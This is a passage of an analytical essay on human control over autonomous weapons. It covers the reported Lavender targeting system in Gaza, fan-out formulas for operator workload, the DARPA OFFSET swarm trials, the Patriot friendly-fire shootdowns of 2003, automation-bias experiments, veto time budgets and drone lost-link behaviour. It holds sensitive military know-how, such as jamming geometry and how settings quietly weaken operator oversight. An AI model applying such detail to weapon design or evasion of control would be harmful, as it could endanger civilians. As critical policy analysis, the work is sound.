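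Some opponents go further and argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. A munition that recognises a single artillery piece might destroy it with a small warhead, whereas an army without such a munition would shell the whole village. Machines also don't panic or seek revenge. Some have suggested that a weapon could hold its fire when it detects an ambulance or a red cross. Article 36 objects that civilians would then have to show that they are civilians, whereas the law presumes that they are. Soldiers might also paint red crosses on their lorries to avoid being attacked.

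The argument from precision seems plausible for some weapons, but it depends heavily on what the army would otherwise use, and it supports only the settings people have tested. The invented munition might kill fewer civilians than artillery at stage 1 but not at stage 3, and a salesperson could describe both versions as the same precise weapon. The argument that existing law suffices has a similar weakness. A commander can apply the law properly only if they know how often the weapon mistakes civilians for targets, and lowering the threshold changes that rate even when the commander's order stays the same.

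The ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature also has a drawback, because an enemy could carry its ammunition in ordinary vans, which autonomous weapons could not attack. Armies could still attack the vans with weapons whose targets a person chooses, but that may be slow or impossible when the enemy jams communications. States have not yet adopted either of the ICRC's rules. A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

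### Lavender

Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza, recommended people as targets to intelligence officers. Humans decided on the attacks and carried them out, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2024) also classifies it this way, even though the organisation campaigns against autonomous weapons. But a weapon that attacked people by itself would also need a rule for who counts as a target, and Israeli officers have described how such a rule can widen during a war.

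+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. According to the officers, a machine called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for similar patterns in the rest of the population. A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and mentions clues such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

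The officers described all three ways of widening. In earlier wars, the army classed only senior commanders as "human targets", people it could kill at home even with civilians around. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it included every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. One officer said that the army at times defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and that Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the team had included civil defence workers in the training data. An officer recalled that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

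About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had marked about 90 percent of them correctly. From then on, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. That check could not detect a civilian man marked by mistake. The officer said such mistakes happened often, for instance when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

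The 10 percent error rate is like the share of mistaken strikes in the example above, not the chance of wrongly marking any one civilian. If it held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. In a population of 2.3 million, that would be fewer than two in every thousand non-militants. But we can't infer the error rate at a lower threshold from a sample drawn at a higher one, and it would probably be higher.

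An officer who defended Lavender trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is the argument from precision again, but Lavender's lack of emotion would not have corrected a mistaken definition of who was a militant.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject these accounts. They say they use no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They describe the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and deny that it is a list of people the army may attack. They also say their rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful.

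Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of AI at Israel's Unit 8200 gave in February 2023, before the war. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. According to +972 Magazine, the officer also said that people set the threshold and made the final decisions. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a November 2023 statement in which the army acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

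The presentation supports the claim that such a tool existed, but not the claims that officers spent 20 seconds on a target or lowered the threshold on slow days. The only public evidence for those claims is the officers' own accounts, which don't fully agree. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but others said the approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks in. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the army used the tool. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

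## How many weapons one operator supervises

The ratio of operators to weapons shows how many weapons one person supervises at once. For the invented munition, it starts at one operator for four munitions and ends at one for sixteen. An army can loosen this limit by adding weapons or by removing operators. If two operators share eight munitions and one moves to another post, the ratio goes from 1:4 to 1:8.

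### Flying, assigning and judging

An operator can do three different jobs. Flying a weapon means steering it from moment to moment. Assigning a task means giving it a goal, such as a building to watch, and letting it find its own way. Judging an attack means deciding whether this weapon should strike this target now, which requires looking at the target and its surroundings.

Automation has taken over much of the flying and made it quicker to assign tasks. It helps less with judging attacks, because a person still has to look at each target. An operator might send fifty drones to search a town with a single command, yet be unable to judge more than two attacks a minute. It would be accurate to say that this operator controls fifty drones only while they are searching.

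### The fan-out formula

Roboticists call the number of robots one person can handle effectively the fan-out. They estimate it from neglect time and interaction time, which *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) defines. Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its expected performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and give it instructions.

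Suppose an operator has just finished with one robot. Until it needs attention again, the operator can deal with others, and their number is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first robot gives:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each hypothetical munition needs a 30-second judgement every ten minutes, it can operate without the operator's attention for the other 9.5 minutes. The fan-out is 9.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 20. Four munitions take up 20 percent of the operator's time, eight take up 40, sixteen take up 80, and twenty take up all of it.

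By this formula, the operator at stage 3 still has time to spare. But the formula gives an upper limit for identical robots doing independent tasks, and it assumes that each robot needs help exactly when the operator is free. Real numbers are often lower. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early experiments by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected that the number depended heavily on the task.

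### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Both delays add to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

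An average wait of 30 seconds would cut the fan-out in the invented example from 20 to about 10.

To measure such delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones in two half-hour sessions. The participants used four versions of the software. In the most automated one, the drones armed themselves and fired unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In the busier sessions, counting the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 percent for the most automated version and by up to 67 percent for the others.

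Most of the waiting time, 63 percent in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones, occurred because operators hadn't noticed a problem. These percentages are rough, with only three people per version. But operators can't veto an attack they haven't noticed, so the problem is serious for any weapon that attacks unless its operator vetoes it.

Even an operator who notices everything will fall behind if requests arrive irregularly. If requests from sixteen munitions were evenly spaced, one would arrive every 37.5 seconds, and the operator would finish each with 7.5 seconds to spare. But vehicles appear at irregular intervals, so when two requests arrive together, one has to wait, and an operator who is busy 80 percent of the time has little time to catch up.

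The average wait follows from a short calculation. Call the busy share of the operator's time b. A new request finds the operator in the middle of a 30-second judgement with probability b, and that judgement has 15 seconds left on average, so this part of the wait averages 15b seconds. The request must also wait for those already in line. Their average number is the arrival rate times the average wait, and each takes 30 seconds. Since the arrival rate times 30 seconds equals b, clearing the line takes b times the average wait. Therefore:

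wait = 15b + b × wait, which gives wait = 15b ÷ (1 − b) seconds

| Illustration only: assumed values | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Three more munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions per operator | 4 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Share of the operator's time | 20% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Average wait before the operator looks | 4 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 285 seconds |
| Requests that wait more than 30 seconds | 2% | 10% | 55% | 87% |

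Going from four munitions to eight adds about 6 seconds to the average wait. Going from eight to sixteen adds 50 seconds, and going from sixteen to nineteen adds almost four minutes. At twenty, the queue of requests keeps growing as long as requests continue. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, which here would mean supervising more than fourteen munitions.

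The table is based on the assumption that requests arrive independently of one another and that a munition keeps finding vehicles while it waits for an answer. But in battle a convoy could trigger all sixteen munitions at once, and the last request would then wait seven and a half minutes.

When an overloaded operator must approve each attack, the wait delays it, perhaps until the target has gone. If the operator has only a veto, the munition attacks when the time to use it runs out, so overload can let attacks proceed unsupervised.

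### A hundred vehicles in a mock town

The best-known evidence for very high ratios comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. It tested swarms, groups of robots that coordinate with one another so that a person can command them together. The final trial was in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system, who mostly took turns directing small drones and ground robots through a virtual reality headset. On the main days of the trial, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles ready and added 30 to 125 simulated ones. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and software used these to estimate workload every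 five seconds. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

About 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) indicated overload. The longest stretch of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the team was struggling with its communications network. On the day important visitors came, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, and 16 percent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes indicated overload.

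The large gap in these figures is visual workload, although Adams and colleagues expected vision to be a main part of the job. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimates of visual workload came from a model of someone supervising one drone. Low workload also doesn't prove good judgement, since an operator who approves everything without looking has a low workload too.

The commanders mainly assigned tasks. They launched a plan prepared in advance, then added orders such as watching a particular building, and the software could choose which vehicles went. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compared this to a quarterback selecting a play. One commander felt "red lined" when picking individual vehicles by hand became necessary. At another point, the position data lagged by half a minute or more, and the same commander described assigning tasks while "flying blind".

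Printed tags, similar to QR codes, represented enemies, non-combatants and explosives, and each vehicle looked up the tags it saw, so no one had to tell a fighter from a civilian by sight. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the operator's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier trials, but the images were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles kept losing contact. These problems suggest that one operator would struggle to inspect the targets of a hundred weapons.

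A second team, from the arms company Northrop Grumman, had one user control 174 vehicles at the same trial. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier operators could handle about eight to twelve robots. The team's system far exceeded this by sending one command to many vehicles. If a 30-second command moves a hundred robots, the interaction time is 0.3 seconds per robot, and the fan-out formula gives a very large number. This works for a command like "search these buildings", but not when the operator has to look at a hundred different vehicles, each with its own surroundings.

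The ratio of 1:174 counts only the single user, who was one of several people keeping the swarm running. Taranta and colleagues describe a commander who made the plan, an operator who turned it into orders, an engineer who watched over the robots and the network, a field operations officer, and support staff. Some of these jobs existed because the trial used small research drones with short battery lives.

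OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct about a hundred vehicles, but it provides almost no evidence that one person can judge the vehicles' attacks.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how changes in the number of drones affect operators. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants named its colour and rated their workload. When the swarm had just grown by two or four drones, they usually rated the workload as equal to or lower than when its size had stayed the same. Jumps of eight or more drones removed this effect and reduced accuracy.

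If the effect holds outside the laboratory, an army that adds munitions two at a time may hear fewer complaints than one that adds eight at once, even if both end up with the same number per operator. The evidence for this is thin, because the changes happened within seconds, participants didn't judge any attacks, and their comments gave the easing-in effect little support. Still, the possibility is a reason not to rely on operators to report that a slowly growing swarm has become too large. The total number matters too, since *From One to Many* (2024) associated larger groups of active robots with higher mental load.

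### From several people per drone to several drones per person

In the war in Ukraine, several people still usually operate one drone, rather than one person supervising several. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, it takes a crew of three to six to hit a target with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Each drone in the mission has its own pilot. Someone else watches the sensors and looks for signs of jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

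With hundreds of thousands of drones in use every month, armies have reason to want smaller crews. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters fly in formation and send pictures to soldiers. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that by June 2026 the French company Thales had begun flight trials of a system that lets one operator control a group of drones. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one operator controlling several drones (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*).

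The United States is heading the same way. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes software that lets one operator control a mixed group of unmanned systems in several domains, such as air and sea. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command as part of a wider effort to adopt cheap drones in large numbers.

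None of these examples shows that one person can judge the attacks of a whole swarm. An operator supervising ten drones that relay video has no attacks to judge. The largest number here comes from an OFFSET trial that used printed tags.

Shrinking a crew also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. Suppose software replaces the pilot, the sensor operator and the engineer, while the commander keeps the decision to attack. The commander still makes that decision, but without a pilot to point out that a suspected target is a tractor, and with more drones to supervise.

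### Software that assigns the targets

Coordinating large numbers of drones requires orchestration software, which combines sensor reports into a shared map, keeps aircraft out of one another's way, tracks which drone belongs to whom, and assigns tasks. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It has since added drone coordination, secure messages and live video with AI analysis. In the United States, the Maven Smart System supports intelligence and targeting, and Anduril's Lattice coordinates the company's drones.

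Suppose sensors detect twelve vehicles while sixteen munitions are in the air. Software could compare each vehicle with the target profile, rank the matches, calculate which munition can reach each vehicle first, and send every munition its target. People still choose the targets if someone examines and approves each pairing, but not if the software sends the orders by itself. Even then, each munition only flies to the target it was sent, so an inspector who took one apart might find an ordinary guided weapon.

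CSIS wants to close this gap by applying the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands munitions as well as to the munitions. The US directive on autonomy already defines these weapons by what they do, but CSIS argues that people still apply the definition only to the drone or munition. CSIS expects orchestration software to make such decisions without a person soon, and it wants the United States to adopt this software faster.

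The proposal makes sense, because a decision moved from a munition to a server still isn't made by a person. But CSIS goes too far in adding that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The narrower test of whether the software can select and engage targets is more useful.

Counting software as the weapon would also create a loophole in this limit. An operator supervising one copy of the software would count as supervising one weapon, even if that copy commanded a thousand munitions. The limit would therefore have to apply to the number of munitions or, better still, the number of attacks one person may have to judge in a given time.

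### One approval for many attacks

There is a reasonable defence of having one operator supervise many weapons. Commanders have long ordered salvos, and nobody expects them to make a separate decision about every shell. By the same reasoning, one person could approve an attack by sixteen munitions as a single decision.

It is sometimes acceptable for one approval to cover several targets. Suppose an army has located sixteen radars that belong to one air defence system. An officer examines each for 30 seconds, which takes eight minutes in total, and then gives one order to attack them all. The officer has judged each target separately and did so before launch, so no munitions are left waiting for a decision. The ICRC accepts that a commander may assess such strikes together. The officer should still be able to remove one radar from the attack without cancelling the other fifteen strikes, for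 instance when an ambulance stops beside it.

The defence is much weaker if the officer spends 30 seconds on all sixteen targets, or less than two seconds on each. Suppose each proposed target independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that the group contains at least one mistake is then 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. An officer who reads "95 percent confidence" next to every symbol would be approving an attack that probably includes a mistake. The mistakes may not be independent, since the same software proposed every target. If it mistakes one tractor for a rocket launcher, it may do the same with the next three.

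If the munitions look for their targets after the officer gives approval, the officer has approved only a search and hasn't judged any target. Someone still ought to look at each vehicle, even if the whole operation is called a single attack.

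## Whether a person can still stop an attack

A weapon that needs an operator's approval will not attack if the operator is too busy to answer, but a weapon that attacks unless the operator vetoes it will. Switching a weapon from approval to veto can therefore change whether it attacks, even if the operator, the screen and the target stay the same.

### Stopping a weapon that is already on its way

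Some weapons let a person stop an attack after launch. For example, the crew of Patriot, a US Army air defence system, can abort a missile in flight (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). An operator may also be able to make a loitering munition break off its attack and go back to searching.

When it is too late to recall a munition, the operator might still divert it to an empty spot nearby, if there is one and enough time remains to reach it. A munition that can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of a dropped stone, moves ½ × 10 × t² metres off course in t seconds. It moves 45 metres in three seconds but only 5 metres in one second, which is too little to save people standing next to the target.

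Automatic self-destruction needs no operator. At an ICRC expert meeting in 2016, a speaker explained that C-RAM, the gun that defends bases against rockets and mortars, fires rounds that destroy themselves if they miss. A loitering munition could likewise destroy itself if it has not attacked within 30 minutes.

A timer like this limits how long a munition can make mistakes, but it can't detect them. If the munition misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier after 12 minutes, the timer won't stop the attack, because it still has 18 minutes left. A person watching the video might see the children and call off the attack.

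### A sixteen-second budget

A veto works only if the operator understands the situation, has enough time and has a way to intervene, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Suppose the invented munition shows its operator a picture of the vehicle it has chosen, a civilian van. The signals between munition and operator take 1 second in total. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to understand the picture and 4 to decide. The munition needs another 3 seconds to break off, so stopping the attack takes 16 seconds.

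All of this has to fit into the abort window. A 20-second window leaves 4 seconds to spare. A 12-second window is too short to stop the attack, because the munition would need to begin turning away after 9 seconds, while the operator is still deciding.

Real people are sometimes faster and sometimes slower. If the total time varies around 16 seconds in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the chance of stopping the attack in time changes with the window as follows:

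| Illustration only: assumed values | 20 seconds | 17 seconds | 15 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for an average response | 4 seconds spare | 1 second spare | 1 second short | 4 seconds short |
| Chance of being in time | 84% | 60% | 40% | 16% |

Cutting the window from 20 seconds to 15 more than halves the operator's chance of acting in time. An operator watching several munitions has even less time. With eight, the operator takes an average of 10 seconds to get to a request, half of a 20-second window.

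The time budget also assumes that the operator can recognise the van as a van. More time won't help if the picture is too blurred for that.

### From approval to a locked final phase

Suppose an earlier version of the invented munition needed the operator's approval for every attack. Operators approve 98 of every 100 targets, and some tanks drive away before the operator responds. The army therefore changes the munition so that it attacks unless the operator vetoes the target within 30 seconds. A later update makes the munition choose its target from closer in, where the camera captures more detail. This improves recognition but cuts the time for a veto to 20 seconds.

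The army then adds more munitions, and the software presents eight attacks at once, with a single button that cancels them all. An operator who spots an ambulance among the targets has to give up seven lawful attacks to save it, and may hesitate. Finally, engineers make the munition ignore commands in its last five seconds, because sharp turns near the ground have made it crash in unexpected places. The screen still counts down from 20, but the operator can cancel only in the first 15 seconds.

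Each change has a sensible reason, and after each one the army can truthfully say that a trained operator supervises all attacks and can intervene. In the first version, no attack happens without the operator's approval, while in the last, the operator has 15 seconds to cancel either all eight attacks or none of them.

The original approval step may have given operators little control. If they approved 98 percent of targets after a glance, as Israeli officers described doing with Lavender's recommendations, the switch to a veto took away less control than it seemed to.

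### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's crew must approve an attack in semi-automatic mode but can only veto one in automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly and civilian aircraft.

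When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because people were too slow to direct each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. But the Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

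On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

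The ministry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds. If the ministry is right, there was ample time for a 16-second response, so time wasn't the main problem. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had hardly taught them to recognise false alarms. According to the ministry, if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado by itself as the aircraft's flight path changed.

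It isn't clear whether this crew approved the attack or just didn't veto it. The ministry describes a crew that decided to launch, while Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns to the way the Army relied on the automatic mode.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect added an approval step, because no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

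It failed on 2 April, when radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion level ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries would then fire by themselves. The first available launcher fired. Since there was no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

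US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. It concluded that they had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The official account of the F/A-18 is harder to reconcile with Hawley's. A news story in the AI Incident Database quotes a Central Command summary in which the operators were sure they had detected a real missile and the command centre ordered two launches. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the summary didn't say how. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to abort the attack after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided against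 disciplinary action.

US Patriot units attacked 11 times in the invasion of Iraq and hit nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. The error rate was high partly because there were few missiles and many aircraft that could be mistaken for them. SpaceNews reports that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles.

### What changed, and what didn't

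After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This restored the need for approval, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to launch no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

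The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wanted operators to have more control and to train on confusing situations that nobody had briefed them about. The Army added similar incidents to its training, taught crews to question the system's classifications, and put more people in a position to check an attack. It also tested a new coordination centre because it no longer considered two people in a van enough.

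These changes had limited success. Hawley observed that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, remained "all-too-frequent" in a later test of Patriot's updated software. Ten years after that, he still found training too short and wrote that officials considered the requirement for human control met if "a warm body" was at the controls.

Other air defence systems have the same problem as Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 of these systems using public sources. Several, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take only about six seconds in automatic mode to go from detecting a target to attacking it. In the time budget above, the operator would need eight seconds just to notice and understand what is happening.

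Bode and Watts conclude that at such speeds, operators whose approval is formally required may in practice have time only to veto an attack. They found that this came about over decades of software updates, each of which automated a few more tasks. Operators had little to do until something went wrong, and then had to understand a very complex system within seconds. A general who asked Hawley for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

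The catalogue shows what these systems can do, which may differ from how armed forces use them. For example, a system that can fire by itself within six seconds might rarely do so. Much of the catalogue relies on manufacturers' claims, and the rules for opening fire are mostly secret.

A more recent accident suggests that people may still be unable to call off an attack in time. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but Seck writes in *Five minutes of chaos* that by the time commanders saw the disaster coming, it was too late to use it. The Navy released its findings a year later, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The investigation blamed rushed training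 and failing equipment, among other things. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

### Experiments on automation bias

Operators with enough time may still accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This is a particular problem for a veto, which is useful only when the operator disagrees with the machine.

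In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only their instruments. Students with the aid caught 59 percent of the problems it failed to point out, while students without it caught 97 percent of the same problems. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

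*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested decisions closer to those made in warfare. In two experiments, about 560 people saw a rapid series of images and had to decide whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. The task was deliberately hard, so some openness to advice was reasonable, but the robot's random answers gave them no information about the target.

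People's trust in AI advice seems to depend on their experience with AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them trust a weapon more than they should.

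None of these experiments tested trained operators with a veto over a real weapon, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how often such a veto would fail. But the Patriot crews' behaviour fits the pattern. Hawley identified automation bias as one of the causes of the shootdowns.

People can also trust a machine too little, so giving them the final say prevents some mistakes but allows others. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Bode and Watts note that the ship's system correctly displayed what the airliner was doing, but the crew disregarded it.

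### When waiting costs lives

Guaranteeing an operator time to veto a shot delays it, and against a fast missile that delay can get people killed. A missile that appears 14 kilometres from a ship, flying at 700 metres per second, will arrive in 20 seconds. If the ship's gun waits 16 seconds for a possible veto, it has four seconds left, and the missile is less than three kilometres away. If dozens of missiles arrive together, even a well-trained crew can't judge each one. Hawley, though a critic of Patriot, considers a high level of automation necessary in that situation.

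Whether it is worth delaying an attack to give an operator time to veto it depends on how often the weapon is wrong and how many real targets get away during the delay. Suppose a ship's gun is wrong once in 1,000 attacks, an operator would stop 80 percent of its mistakes, and the delay would let 30 percent of real missiles through. Over 1,000 attacks, the delay would prevent less than one mistake on average and let about 300 missiles through, so it would not be worthwhile.

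For the invented munition at stage 1, about 18 of every 100 attacks are mistaken, and the operator would again stop 80 percent of those. If 5 percent of the real targets escape during the delay, the veto saves 14 or 15 civilian vehicles and lets about four real targets escape. So few would escape because most vehicles on the ground don't get far in 16 seconds, and the munition can keep circling. A real target that escapes usually poses no immediate danger to the people who launched the munition.

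Some ground targets are more urgent, such as a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, which may kill people if the munition waits. That is a good reason to have an operator ready and watching. The operator is still needed because a rocket launcher can look much like an ordinary lorry. For launchers alone, an army could also shorten the time the operator has to stop the attack, provided it has tested how often the munition confuses them with something else.

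Missile defence systems do not necessarily have low error rates either. The system that shot down the F/A-18 was set to intercept ballistic missiles, the task for which the argument for speed is strongest. In the crowded airspace of 2003, two of Patriot's 11 attacks were mistakes, a rate far higher than one in 1,000.

The ICRC has suggested designing autonomous weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time to intervene before an attack. If every weapon were designed this way, some ships would be defenceless against the fastest missiles. The proposal seems reasonable for attacks on ground targets, as long as "enough time" is based on measurements of real operators and not set by the weapon's designers.

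Whether a person has time to stop the same gun from firing can depend on the target. Bode and Watts report that Phalanx and similar naval guns can also fire at small boats, and that the manufacturer of a Russian model, the AK-630M-2, advertises it for use against enemy troops on shore. A motorboat 4 kilometres away that approaches at 20 metres per second needs more than three minutes to reach the ship, so the crew has time to find out whether it is a fishing boat, even if the gun could open fire in six seconds.

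## What the weapon does when communications fail

An operator can stop an attack only while the weapon receives commands. Most drones depend on a radio link, which carries pictures and alerts to the operator and commands back to the drone. When the link fails, the operator usually can't see the attack or stop it. The weapon then follows its lost-link behaviour, which people programmed before the flight.

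The two directions can also fail separately, because a jammer drowns out a receiver with noise. If it overwhelms the drone's receiver, the operator might watch the drone dive at a bus and be unable to call it off. If it overwhelms the operator's receiver, the drone can still receive a command to turn away, but the screen goes blank and the operator has to decide without seeing the target.

### Why links often fail near the target

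Suppose an operator and a jammer transmit with equal power, and the jammer is beside the target, 10 km from the operator. Halfway to the target, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. When it is 500 metres from the target, it is 9.5 km from the operator. Because a signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance, the jammer's signal is then 19², or 361, times as strong as the operator's. Better radios and antennas resist some of the jamming, but the jammer's advantage still grows as the drone approaches.

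The ground can also block the signal. Over flat land, an antenna 2 metres high has a line of sight of about 41 km to a drone flying at 100 metres, but only about 12 km once the drone descends to 4 metres. Trees and houses shorten both distances. A pilot can lose the video feed in the final dive even if nobody is jamming it.

A link can also fail because of a decision far from the battlefield. In November 2026, speed restrictions on Starshield, a SpaceX satellite communications service, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

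A weapon that attacks unless its operator vetoes the attack has a further problem, because it receives nothing both when the operator agrees and when a jammer blocks the veto. Engineers can solve this by making the operator's equipment send a short signal every second and having the weapon treat the link as lost when the signal has been missing for a set time.

The time a munition waits before reacting to a lost link is also a setting. At 30 metres per second, a munition with a two-second limit flies 60 metres before it reacts. With a 30-second limit, it flies 900 metres, which is enough to finish many attacks. An army might choose the longer limit to avoid false alarms, and the manual could still list the lost-link behaviour as "break off".

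### Five behaviours

The main lost-link behaviours, from the one that leaves least to the machine to the one that leaves most, are:

1. Return, land or self-destruct.
2. Wait, without attacking, for contact to resume.
3. Finish an attack on a target that a person chose.
4. Switch to another target of the same kind if the first has gone.
5. Search for new targets.

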